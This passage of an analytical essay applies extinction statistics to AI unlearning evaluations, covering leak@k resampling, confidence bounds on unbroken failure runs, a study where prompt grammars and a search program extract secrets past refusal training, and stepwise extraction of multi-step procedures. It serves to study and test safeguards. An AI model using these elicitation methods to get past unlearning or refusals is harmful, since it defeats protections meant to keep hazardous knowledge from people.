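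Caley and Barry then let the population grow or shrink, with detection and extinction depending on its size. With the same carcass data, the estimated probability of survival was now 26.9%, or 40.7% if the foxes had arrived in 1999 instead of 2001. A shrinking population is more likely to die out but also harder to find, and they had too few sightings to separate the two effects. They concluded that methods that assume constant probabilities are probably less accurate than they appear when nobody can justify that assumption.

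For a frozen AI model, only the detection half of this calculation matters. The detection probability can't be estimated from a record without successes, so it has to come from knowledge of the searches.

### What one failed search is worth

Let q be the probability, before a search, that the species survives, and d the detection probability, the chance that the search finds the species if it is present. A search can come back empty because the species survives and the searchers missed it, which has probability q(1 − d), or because the species is gone, which has probability 1 − q. The probability of survival after the failure is the first as a share of the total:

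q′ = q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q).

This is Ramsey and colleagues' formula for absence, rewritten for survival. If q is 0.5, the same failure to find lowers the probability of survival to 0.09 when d is 0.9, but only to 0.41 when d is 0.3. A tester who believes that d is 0.9 when it is really 0.3 will therefore report a 9% chance of survival when the correct figure is 41%.

Each failed search multiplies the odds that the capability survives by 1 − d, where d is the probability that the search would find the capability if it still existed. Seven independent failures with d = 0.3 therefore lower those odds slightly more than one failure with d = 0.9.

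People can easily overrate d. Kodikara and colleagues describe the Aldabra banded snail, which nobody had seen since 1997. Systematic, targeted surveys in 2005 and 2006 found none, and a researcher declared it extinct in 2007. It was found again in 2014. If each survey had had a 90% chance of finding the snail, the chance of both missing it would have been only 1%. The failures may have been bad luck, but more likely the surveys had a lower chance of success than their thoroughness suggested.

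### Building a detection probability from its parts

In 2019 Thompson, Kodikara and colleagues, in *Bayesian updating to estimate extinction from sequential observation data*, broke d into three factors that experts can estimate separately. One is ε, the share of the species' likely habitat that the survey covered. Another is p(r), the chance that the surveyors would have recorded the species, and the last is p(i), the chance that they could have identified it reliably from what they recorded. Then

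d = ε × p(r) × p(i).

The model updates year by year, using each year's result as the next year's prior. A valid record raises the probability that the species survives, by an amount that depends on how certain the identification is. A year in which a dedicated survey fails to find the species is an "active" failure. A year without a survey counts as a "passive" failure, because a local naturalist might still have noticed the species. The IUCN's *Red List Guidelines* (2025) also have a section on a "Records and Surveys Model".

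Thompson and colleagues applied their model to the Alaotra grebe, a water bird from Madagascar last recorded in 1988. For a typical active survey, the middle estimates were 0.875 for coverage, 0.80 for recording and 0.925 for identification, which makes d about 0.65. For a passive year they were 0.025, 0.50 and 0.375, which makes d about 0.005. One active survey without a sighting was therefore about as strong evidence of extinction as 220 passive years without one.

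After three failed surveys, the grebe's probability of survival fell from 50% in 1990 to 4.2% by 1995. But the experts had given ranges, and the same surveys leave a probability of about 11% at the low end of every range and less than 1% at the high end. BirdLife International's *Alaotra Grebe Tachybaptus rufolavatus* reports that the methods researchers have tried on this bird first reached 95% confidence in its extinction at dates between 1989 and the start of 2005.

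Methods that leave out survey effort can produce much more extreme figures. The British Ornithologists' Union describes a study that applied three models to the slender-billed curlew, a wader with no undisputed photograph since 1995. Under one of them, by Solow and Beet, the chance that the species had survived to 2022 was below 0.000005%. Thompson and colleagues point out that this model uses no information on detection probability or survey effort. Extinction was highly probable under all three models, and that may well be right, but the Solow and Beet figure can't be more reliable than the assumption that people would have kept noticing any surviving curlews.

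Including search effort helps. In *An experimental test of a Bayesian method for inferring extinction*, Clements, Lee and McCarthy (2014) tested a forerunner of the grebe model on laboratory populations of a single-celled organism, simulating searches of different intensity. It generally did better than Solow's Bayesian method, which ignores effort. But the model tended to infer extinction too early when the organism was hard to detect, and a decline in searching over time still caused errors. They estimated detectability from the sightings up to the last one. This average includes times when the population was larger, so it may overstate the chance of finding the last few individuals.

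### When repeating a search stops helping

The grebe calculation multiplies the odds by the same factor after every survey, as if each survey had a fresh chance of reaching the surviving birds. That is reasonable if the birds move around. Suppose instead that the last grebes stay in one spot, which could be anywhere in the habitat, and that surveyors cover the same 87.5% of the habitat each time. Three failures then leave a 12% probability of survival instead of 4%. However often they repeat the survey, the probability can't fall below 11%, because the birds might be in the 12.5% they never visit.

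A different search method can detect what repeating the first one would miss, but the two sets of results may be hard to reconcile. In Tasmania, an analysis of fox DNA in predator droppings had concluded that foxes were widespread in 2010. Caley, Ramsey and Barry (2015), in *Inferring the Distribution and Demography of an Invasive Species from Sighting Data*, noted that this seemed at odds with the lack of confirmed road-killed foxes since 2006. *Making inference from wildlife collision data* added a third source, records of aircraft striking animals on runways, and found further evidence against a widespread population, but it did not conclude that Tasmania had no foxes. To combine such evidence, an analyst has to judge what each method could have detected and how often it gives false alarms, because hours spent on different methods can't be meaningfully added together.

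### Kinds of effort in testing a model

The three factors of the grebe model have analogues in tests of an AI model. Coverage is the share of the relevant prompts and settings that the testers tried, recording is the chance that their samples show the capability there, and identification is the chance that the grader recognises it. Coverage is the hardest to estimate, because testers have no map of all the relevant prompts and settings.

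Drawing more samples per prompt improves only the chance of recording the capability. If a prompt elicits the capability 1% of the time, n independent samples detect it with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1% for one sample, 47% for 64 and 87% for 200. Starting from even odds that the capability survives, 200 failures would lower the probability of survival to 12%, but only if a surviving capability would show up 1% of the time on that prompt.

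Suppose instead that the capability shows up in 1% of samples on one prompt in 50 and never on the others. The testers choose prompts at random and can draw 10,000 samples.

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2% |
| 100 | 100 | 72% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 86% |

Every row has the same total number of samples, so the total can't measure effort. The best way to divide the samples depends on how the capability is spread over prompts, which the testers don't know.

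The strength of evidence from a failed search also depends on decoding settings. Under greedy decoding, repeated samples are identical, so a thousand provide no more evidence than one. A higher temperature makes unlikely answers more likely, but it also makes long exact answers harder to complete because each token is more likely to be wrong.

A tester with access to the weights (the model's parameters) can compute the probability of a known text directly instead of waiting for it to appear, so a single calculation can find a probability of one in a million. This only works for answers the tester thinks to look for. The tester can also train the model further, which may recover a capability that no prompt could reach. But further training also changes the model, so relearning tests need a comparison model.

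Search effort has no common unit that would let us compare 5,000 samples with 50 training steps, so each kind of search needs its own detection probability. The resulting factors can be multiplied together only if the searches miss independently, which they often won't. If unlearning has taught a model to refuse direct questions on a topic, a hundred rewordings of one such question will tend to fail together.

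### Sampling the same question many times

Repeated sampling is the kind of effort that is easiest to measure, and Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured what it does to the apparent success of unlearning. They first posted the paper in November 2025 and later revised it. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled answers to one question:

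leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)],

where each score S runs from 0, for no leak, to 1. If every score is either 0 or 1, this is the probability that at least one of the k answers leaks.

The obvious way to estimate it is to draw k answers and take the highest score. That is correct on average but noisy. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, usually 200. If c of the n answers leak, the estimate is

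1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. It is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n would include a leak. With two leaks in 200 answers, the estimate of leak@64 is 54%. For scores between 0 and 1, they apply the formula at every threshold and average, which amounts to sorting the scores and computing

Σ (s₍ⱼ₎ − s₍ⱼ₋₁₎)(1 − C(j − 1, k)/C(n, k)),

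with j running from 1 to n and s₍₀₎ = 0. Both versions are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average over many repetitions. A single run can still mislead. If the elicitation probability is 0.01, all 200 answers will be clean 13% of the time, and the estimate will be zero for every k. How large a probability such a run leaves open is a question for confidence bounds.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also fit a curve to the way leakage grows with k:

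L_k = 1 − (1 − L₁)k^(−γ).

L₁ is the leakage from one sample, and a smaller γ means slower growth. For a single question with a fixed elicitation probability, the chance of no leak would shrink geometrically, much faster than this. A benchmark mixes questions that leak within a few samples with questions that rarely leak, and the mixture can produce a slower curve.

### From greedy answers to 128 samples

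The fullest results concern TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. Reisizadeh and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model that had learned about all 200 authors and then had to forget 20 of them. The benchmark has 400 questions about those 20. A second language model judged whether each answer implied the correct one.

Most unlearning benchmarks use greedy decoding, which tests only one answer per question. After unlearning with a common method called NPO, 19% of the greedy answers leaked. Random sampling gave a similar average, 20.5%, because two changes nearly cancelled out. On questions where the greedy answer had leaked, the leakage rate fell from 100% to 62.4%. On questions where the greedy answer was safe, it rose from 0% to 10.7%, so a user who keeps sampling can get answers that the greedy test recorded as forgotten.

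Drawing more samples exposed more leakage only when the settings allowed enough variety. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. On TOFU, leakage rose clearly with the number of samples when p was 1, even at a temperature of 0.2, but hardly grew when p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1. A tester who drew 128 samples with p at 0.2 would mostly have been repeating the same search.

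An example from another benchmark, where the forgotten fact was the price of a driving test, suggests why a little variety matters so much. In two answers that leaked the price, the average probability of the correct next token rose from 0.18 for the first digit to 0.86 for the last. Once the model had produced the start of the answer by chance, it was likely to complete it.

The table gives the TOFU results with temperature and p both at 1. Because the scores are 0 or 1, each figure is the average probability that a question leaks at least once.

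| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.359 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 | 0.155 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 | 0.293 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 | 0.223 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 | 0.135 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 | 0.141 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.149 | 0.027 |
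| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.006 |

The number of samples can change which method looks better. With one sample, LoUK leaks less than half as much as BLUR-NPO, but with 128 it leaks more. For LoUK, the fitted curve predicts leakage of 0.29 at 8 samples and 0.52 at 128, but the measured values are 0.20 and 0.60. Measured leakage is growing faster than the curve at the end of the tested range, so extrapolating from the curve would be risky.

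Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting is too strong for TOFU. The retrained model was not trained on the 20 authors, yet it gives a matching answer to 62% of the questions within 128 tries, presumably because many answers are guessable. GradDiff and NPO leak more than this model at every k, which is evidence that knowledge survived. BLUR-NPO and LoUK leak less than it at every k up to 128, so by the working definition their leakage on this test is not evidence of survival. An average over 400 questions could still hide individual facts that survived.

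### News articles and hazardous biology

On MUSE-News, a benchmark built from BBC articles, the score was the share of the reference answer's wording that a response reproduced. As the number of samples increased from one to 128, the average best score rose from 0.23 to 0.94 for NPO, from 0.22 to 0.93 for GradDiff, from 0.12 to 0.79 for BLUR-NPO and from 0.38 to 0.97 for the original model. Guessing also matters on this benchmark. In one example, the best of 64 samples from the retrained model gave the correct new number of a Polish bus route, though the model had not trained on the article.

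The experiment used the biology part of the third benchmark, WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge with four-option questions. NPO's accuracy stayed at 26%, about chance, at every k and every setting. Reisizadeh and colleagues attribute this to excessive forgetting that disrupted the model's ability to choose an answer. When they added an option for not knowing, the NPO model chose it 94% of the time, compared with 12% for the original model. The NPO model's free-form answers were often gibberish, and more samples of that kind can't show much about what it still knows.

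For RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal activity on the topic, accuracy rose with k. That alone is weak evidence, since random guessing on a four-option question has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight independent tries. The free-form answers are more informative. A judging model found almost no leakage from RMU when temperature and p were both 0.2, but leakage rose clearly with k when both were 1.

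### Training against the search

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a remedy, RULE, which makes repeated sampling part of unlearning. It starts with ordinary unlearning, then samples many answers to each question in the forget set, adds those that leak to the material to forget, and trains again. On TOFU they drew 20 answers per question in each of three rounds. The resulting model scored 0.397 on the authors it was supposed to remember, slightly better than the original's 0.369.

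RULE's leakage stayed near zero, at 0.041 with 128 samples. The paper's abstract calls this no leakage, but 0.041 of 400 questions is about 16 questions, and leakage was still rising with the number of samples. The rate is also far below the retrained model's 0.622, which suggests that RULE suppressed the correct answers, including lucky guesses.

On TOFU, RULE used the same 400 questions for training and testing, and the same scoring model to identify leaks in both. On MUSE-News, Reisizadeh and colleagues kept the training and test questions from overlapping. RULE's leakage there was 0.68 with 128 samples, compared with 0.79 for the BLUR-NPO model it started from, a much smaller improvement than on TOFU. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it is what we would expect if RULE mainly removed the answers its own searches could find.

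Generating all 80,000 answers for a TOFU test took ten minutes, so testers can easily draw more samples from the same 400 questions. But new phrasings or further training would better test whether RULE removed the knowledge.

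## How much does an unbroken run of failures rule out?

An elicitation probability of 1% would produce 200 straight failures on one prompt 13% of the time, so a run of that length doesn't rule it out. The run does set an upper limit on the probability, because 200 straight failures become implausible if the probability is high enough.

### The exact bound and the rule of three

If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. The upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to a chosen error rate α:

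(1 − p)ⁿ = α, and therefore p = 1 − α^(1/n).

For 200 failures and α = 0.05, the upper bound on the probability of success is 1.49%. If the true probability were higher, 200 straight failures would have had less than a 5% chance. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for small trials of new treatments in which no patient suffers a particular side effect.

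When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), so the upper bound on p is close to ln(1/α)/n. For α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is 2.996, so after n failures and no successes, the success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is known as the "rule of three".

| Failures in a row | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 200 | 1.49% | 1.50% |
| 520 | 0.574% | 0.577% |
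| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

Solving for n instead gives the number of failures needed to exclude a rate of ε or more:

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − ε).

Ruling out a success rate of one in a hundred at 95% confidence takes 299 consecutive failures. One in a thousand takes 2,995, and one in a million takes about three million. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same rule to software and finds that a target of one failure in a billion runs requires three billion runs without a failure. Raising the confidence level adds far less testing. Moving from 95% to 99% increases the requirement for one in a thousand only from 2,995 to 4,603. Because excluding rarer successes takes so many more attempts, some researchers try to forecast them from other measurements instead.

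Ecologists use the same arithmetic to plan surveys. If individuals of a species are scattered at random with an average of m per sample, the probability that n samples all contain none is e^(−nm). A survey therefore needs about 3/m samples to have a 95% chance of finding the species. *Detecting target species* (Delgado, 2022) extends two older models of this kind to finite areas and to surveyors who sometimes overlook what is there.

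The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators want companies to use 3/n as the frequency of a side effect that no trial participant had. After a small trial, the listed frequency of a very rare side effect can therefore be well above the true one. A finite run of failures can support the claim that p is below some ε, but never that p is 0, as Chang (2026) shows in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*.

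A 95% confidence level, like the p-values of the gap tests, is not the probability that the capability is gone. If survival and extinction start out equally likely, 2,995 failures lower the probability of survival to about 5% if a surviving capability would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being elicited on each attempt, but only to 43% if that chance would be one in ten thousand.

Testers can stop or continue at any point as long as every attempt has failed, because the bound for an unbroken run of failures holds at every length at once. The bound no longer holds if they discard successes. A capability with an elicitation probability of 1% has only a 5% chance of failing all of its first 299 attempts. But if the testers dismiss each success as a grading error and restart the count, they will reach 299 straight failures after about 1,900 attempts on average. For records that contain successes,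 Chang points to confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid no matter when the tester stops.

### A bound on what the tester sampled

The success rate in these formulas depends on the test as well as the model. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) points out that it depends on how testers try to elicit the behaviour, how they score the answers, what kind of attacker they assume and how they sample.

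What 3,000 failures rule out depends on how the prompts were chosen. If all the failures are answers to one prompt, they bound the elicitation probability at 0.1% for that prompt only. If they are single answers to 3,000 prompts drawn at random from a collection, they bound the average probability over the collection at 0.1%. The collection could still contain prompts that elicit the capability every time, as long as they make up less than 0.1% of it. The bound on the average is therefore little reassurance if an attacker can choose the prompt.

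If the 3,000 failures are 100 answers to each of 30 random prompts, the count is even more misleading, because the answers to one prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts. The sample size for estimating the share of prompts on which the capability ever appears is 30, so the upper bound on that share is 9.5% at best.

Kaur also calculates how far a clean run should shift our beliefs. Let q₁ be the chance that one attempt succeeds if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the chance if it is acceptably safe. Then n failures multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by

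[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

The formula also fits the working definition of extinction if q₁ is the success rate on a model that kept the capability and q₀ is the rate on one that never learned it. If q₁ is one in a thousand and q₀ is half that, failures on all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, multiply the odds that the capability remains by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. A single failure would divide the odds by nine if the procedure succeeded 90% of the time on a dangerous model and 10% of the time on a safe one. If it succeeded equally often on both, a failure would provide no evidence, however high the success rate.

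Kaur audited eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. With a practical ceiling of 100,000 independent trials, a run that shows no harm can't halve the odds of a harm rate below about 1 in 70,000 against a rate half as large. The ceiling seems too low for repeated sampling, since Reisizadeh and colleagues generated 80,000 answers in ten minutes when they measured leak@k. It is more realistic for independent prompts, which someone has to devise.

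### Declaring many capabilities absent at once

Developers rarely try to remove just one fact from a model. Suppose they try to remove 100 capabilities but all of them survive, and each attempt to elicit one has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. If testers make 3,000 attempts at each capability, each has a 5% chance of never being elicited. About five will therefore look absent, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%.

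The standard remedy is to divide the error rate by the number of capabilities, M. The bound then becomes

ln(M/α)/n,

which holds for all M capabilities together with 95% confidence if α is 0.05. For 100 capabilities and 3,000 failures each, it is 0.25% instead of 0.1%. Getting back to 0.1% takes about 7,600 failures per capability. The correction grows slowly, and for 10,000 capabilities the figure would be about 12,200. In the TOFU test of 400 questions, a model that gave 200 clean answers to every question would have a bound of 1.5% for any one question chosen in advance, but 4.4% for all of them at once.

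The correction should count every capability tested, including those that were elicited and so are plainly not absent. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, warn that counting only the capabilities nobody managed to elicit gives a bound that is wrong too often. Suppose all 100 capabilities survive and each has a 0.15% chance of being elicited on any attempt, which leaves a 1% chance that it is never elicited in 3,000 attempts. Usually only a few capabilities, if any, will go unelicited. If one does, correcting for one capability gives an upper bound of 0.10% on the elicitation probability, and if two do, correcting for two gives 0.12%. Both bounds are below the true value. The method fails in this way about 63% of the time instead of 5%, because the capabilities it counts went unelicited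 through luck.

The safe choice is therefore to use the full M from before the tests. Colombi and colleagues do tighten the bound validly, by replacing M with an effective number, calculated from the data, that counts unseen categories in full and discounts those that turned up often. They also prove that no valid method can do much better than ln(K/α)/n, where K is the number of categories still unseen.

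All of this requires a known M. If the number of categories is unlimited, Colombi and colleagues show that no useful bound can depend on the number of samples alone. Similarly, the claim that a model has lost "all hazardous knowledge of chemistry" has no M, so an unbroken run of failures can support it only after someone turns it into a finite list.

### Running every prompt in a small domain

Testers normally can't find out what their samples missed. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, built a case small enough to check completely. They invented 16-character secrets, tied each to a project name, and fine-tuned language models to memorize them. They then trained the models to refuse requests for the secrets, at several levels of strictness. Refusal training resembles suppression rather than unlearning, but the statistics of looking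 for a leak are the same in either case.

The complete check used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, at three levels of refusal training with eight secrets each, giving 48 pairs of secret and model version. For each secret, Feng and Stiller generated all 4,096 (8⁴) prompts from a fixed grammar with eight options for each of four parts: a role for the speaker, a request, an output format and a circumstance that adds pressure. The models answered with greedy decoding, and an answer counted as a leak if it contained the whole secret, directly or in a common text encoding. The original models, which had never been exposed to the secrets, produced no leaks in 65,536 answers.

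Thirty of the 48 pairs leaked on at least one prompt. Those 30 pairs each leaked on between 1 and 722 prompts, and 13 of them leaked on seven or fewer.

If w of the 4,096 prompts leak, a random selection of B different prompts misses them all with probability

C(4096 − w, B)/C(4096, B),

where C again counts the possible selections. Averaged over the 30 leaking pairs, 256 random prompts would miss every leak 41% of the time. That is an expected 12.3 pairs wrongly passed, and the 13 pairs with the fewest leaking prompts account for 10.5 of them. If only one prompt leaks, the chance of finding it is simply the share of prompts tried. A 95% chance then takes 3,892 of the 4,096. With seven leaking prompts it takes 1,426, and with twenty, 569.

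After 256 clean draws without repeats, the 95% upper confidence limit is 46 leaking prompts (47 if repeats are allowed), or 1.1% of the grammar. In Feng and Stiller's counts, 20 of the 30 leaking pairs had 46 leaking prompts or fewer. For those pairs, it would have been correct to conclude that at most 46 prompts leak, but wrong to conclude that none do.

Feng and Stiller tried a search rule favouring grammar options that have already produced leaks. In 256 draws, it typically found 28% of a pair's leaking prompts, compared with 6% expected from random selection. But it missed 43% of the leaking pairs entirely, slightly more than random selection would. The rule learns from successes, so it has little information to guide it when every draw has failed.

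### When a complete check isn't complete

These figures come from running the prompts one at a time. Feng and Stiller also ran the same prompts in batches of eight, and the verdict changed for one pair. Qwen3-8B with the strictest refusal training leaked one of its secrets on one of the 4,096 prompts in the batched run and on none in the one-at-a-time run. Across the 48 pairs, the two runs produced 2,489 and 2,485 leaks, but their results differed on 342 individual prompts. Rounding is a likely cause, since batching can slightly change a model's arithmetic and so change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause. Repeating the one-at-a-time run in the same order reproduced every answer exactly.

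The same pair also shows that a safe verdict on one grammar is weak evidence of safety on other prompts. The pair had passed the complete one-at-a-time check, but in a separate experiment a program recovered the secret within 256 queries. The program recombined and altered prompts, keeping those whose answers contained longer pieces of the secret. Both the prompts and the way they were run differed from the earlier check, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

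The search missed leaks too. It failed to recover the secret from 15 of the 30 pairs that both methods tested, even though ten of those 15 leaked somewhere in the grammar. Across a larger set of 423 pairs, it left an average of 82% of secrets unrecovered after 16 queries and 51% after 256. A tester who stopped at 16 queries would have missed many secrets that a longer search recovered.

### A witness, a rate and a certificate

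Feng and Stiller distinguish three claims that people easily run together when a test finds nothing.

| Claim | What it takes | In the 48 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| This secret leaks | One leaking prompt that others can rerun (a "witness") | True of 30 pairs |
| At most a given share of prompts leak | Random draws from a stated set of prompts | 256 clean draws would support a limit of 1.1% |
| No prompt in the set leaks | A check of every prompt, or a proof | True of 18 pairs, with prompts run one at a time |

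When random testing finds no failures, it supports only an upper limit on the failure rate. Announcements of successful unlearning often sound like claims that no prompt can elicit the capability, which more random testing will not establish. A tester who learns only whether each prompt leaked would have to try every prompt to establish that. With 4,096 possible prompts, a model that leaks only on the last one tested would give the same 4,095 clean replies as a safe model.

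Checking every prompt is impractical outside a toy domain. Llama 1's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token prompts. The alternative is a proof based on the model's parameters.

### Why proofs of absence are hard

Feng and Stiller asked how much computation such a proof needs when the certifier has a full description of the model. A leak is easy to verify by running the prompt and reading the answer. Deciding whether a leaking prompt exists is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. To prove this, they constructed a model that prints the secret exactly when the prompt solves a given logic puzzle, so a fast method that could always find leaks would also solve all such puzzles quickly.

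Certifying that no prompt makes a model leak amounts to proving that a puzzle has no solution. A solution is a short proof that a puzzle is solvable, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every unsolvable puzzle, and most complexity theorists believe none exists. If they are right, some models never leak, but have no short proof of this that others could check quickly.

Certification is even harder when outputs are sampled at random. Suppose the claim is that no prompt leaks with a probability above 1%. Checking even one prompt may require counting the share of all possible random outcomes that leak, and the claim covers every prompt. Testing a sample of outputs avoids this count only if the true probability is clearly above or below 1%.

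Feng and Stiller also considered the developer's problem of finding a modification that prevents leaks on every prompt while keeping a list of harmless answers unchanged. Unlearning methods attempt something close to this. For models without random sampling, this problem is one level above certifying a finished model in the standard ranking of difficulty.

Under assumptions that most theorists accept, these worst-case results rule out an efficient method that works for every possible model, but models that people actually train may be easier to certify. Feng and Stiller describe a restricted design that allows efficient certification, in which early layers attend only to nearby tokens and a single attention head then combines information from the whole prompt. With two layers that attend to the whole prompt, the problem can become hard again. Their theorems concern idealised networks, and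 the experiment with the Qwen models tested none of these theorems.

A proof can also rule out failure on some inputs and leave the rest to sampling, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* describes for ordinary software. If the proof covers all but a thousandth of the inputs, the number of clean runs needed falls from three billion to about three million, all drawn from that remainder. Such a proof is hard to get for language models.

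A trusted filter can easily guarantee no leaks on any prompt by replacing every leaking answer with a harmless one, provided that it recognises a leak in every form that matters. But the filter only suppresses the capability. It leaves the model unchanged, so anyone with access to the parameters could run the model without the filter.

### Capabilities made of several steps

Some capabilities, such as carrying out a long technical procedure, require every step to succeed. Complete successes may be so rare that testers test each step separately, starting the model at the beginning of that step. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested AI agents this way on a four-step task called "Implement paper". Two versions of Google's Gemini 1.0 each made ten unaided attempts at every step and failed them all.

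In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) used this record to ask how many attempts an agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The answer depends on what a failed attempt erases.

They worked at 97.5% confidence, so α is 1/40. If the steps have success probabilities p₁ to p₄, the record of 40 failures has probability

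[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]¹⁰,

and the probabilities that remain plausible are those that make this at least 1/40. Among them, the chance of passing all four steps in a row is highest when the steps are equally difficult. Each then has a success probability of 1 − 40^(−1/40), or 8.8%.

Suppose first that any failure sends the agent back to the start. It then needs four successes in a row, which have a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. In B single-step attempts, such a streak can begin at B − 3 places, so the chance of completion is at most (B − 3) × 0.088⁴. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof that avoids some double counting raises the limit to 185.

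If the agent instead keeps every step it completes, it needs only four successes across all its attempts, and the limit falls to 10 attempts. The difference grows quickly with more attempts. The same 40 failures are compatible with a risk below 0.6% over 100 attempts if failure erases everything, and with a 98% chance of completion over 100 attempts if progress is kept and each step has an 8.8% probability of success.

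The amount of testing needed differs just as much. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that to keep the risk to 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-step task, testers need to see about 1,200 failures in a row if progress is lost and 16 million if it is kept.

The analysis concerns agents, but it also applies to unlearned knowledge if that knowledge comes in steps. Someone extracting a procedure from a language model can write down each correct step and ask for the next one, so a failed answer doesn't erase earlier progress. The limit for cases where progress is kept therefore applies, unless the person can't tell a correct step from a wrong one.

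Both limits rest on the untested assumption that, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of success at each step is no higher in deployment than in the tests from prepared starting points. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues list several ways this assumption can fail. The prepared starting points may differ from the situations an agent reaches by itself, the agent may improve with practice, or all the attempts may share a hidden cause. They also cite a finding by Højmark and colleagues that estimates built from separate steps can fall below the success rate on the whole task.

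For a suppressed capability, a hidden cause is a serious possibility. If an unlearned model merely refuses to discuss a topic, a phrasing that gets past the refusal might elicit all four steps. Suppose 8.8% of phrasings do this and the rest elicit none. Tests of each step with fresh phrasings would still show 8.8% per step, but the chance of eliciting the whole procedure with one phrasing would also be 8.8%, not 6 in 100,000.

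## Can successes too rare to appear in testing be estimated?

A prompt that has failed in every test may still have a measurable elicitation probability. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models trained to refuse them. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

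A request that fails under greedy decoding might succeed once in 200 samples or once in a billion. Measuring the probability of success distinguishes these cases, and how that probability varies across tested prompts gives some information about untested ones. Researchers developed the methods below for harmful or unwanted answers in general, so applying them to unlearned capabilities is an extrapolation.

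### Forecasting the most revealing prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to estimate successes too rare to appear in testing in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. From at most 1,000 test prompts, they tried to forecast the highest elicitation probability among tens of thousands of prompts of the same kind.

They began by measuring the elicitation probability p of each test prompt. In most experiments they fixed one target answer and computed its probability directly from the model's token probabilities. They then converted each p into a score,

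ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and spreads out the very small values. If a prompt has the i-th highest score among m, roughly a share i/(m + 1) of all such prompts should score higher. For the ten highest scores, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of this share, S:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds,

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,

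and reversing the transformation turns it back into a probability. (Jones and colleagues print this formula with the wrong sign for b.) The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the same branch of statistics that supplies the Weibull form for optimal linear estimation. The theory allows three families of tails, and in one of them, the Gumbel family, ln S is nearly straight at high scores.

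On this scale, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of p by the same proportion. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast shrinks it by another third with each further tenfold increase.

| One prompt in | has an elicitation probability above | Source |
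|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly have recorded only failures, with no hint that a larger set contains prompts that succeed once in 60 tries.

### How good the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and tested four versions of Anthropic's Claude. They fitted a line to the top ten scores from 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low in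 72%.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, against 2.4 for the baseline. If the 72% figure and this average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000.

They also forecast the chance of at least one success when each of n prompts is sampled once, 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the chance that prompt i succeeds on a single sample. This can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to succeed. With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, it is 63%.

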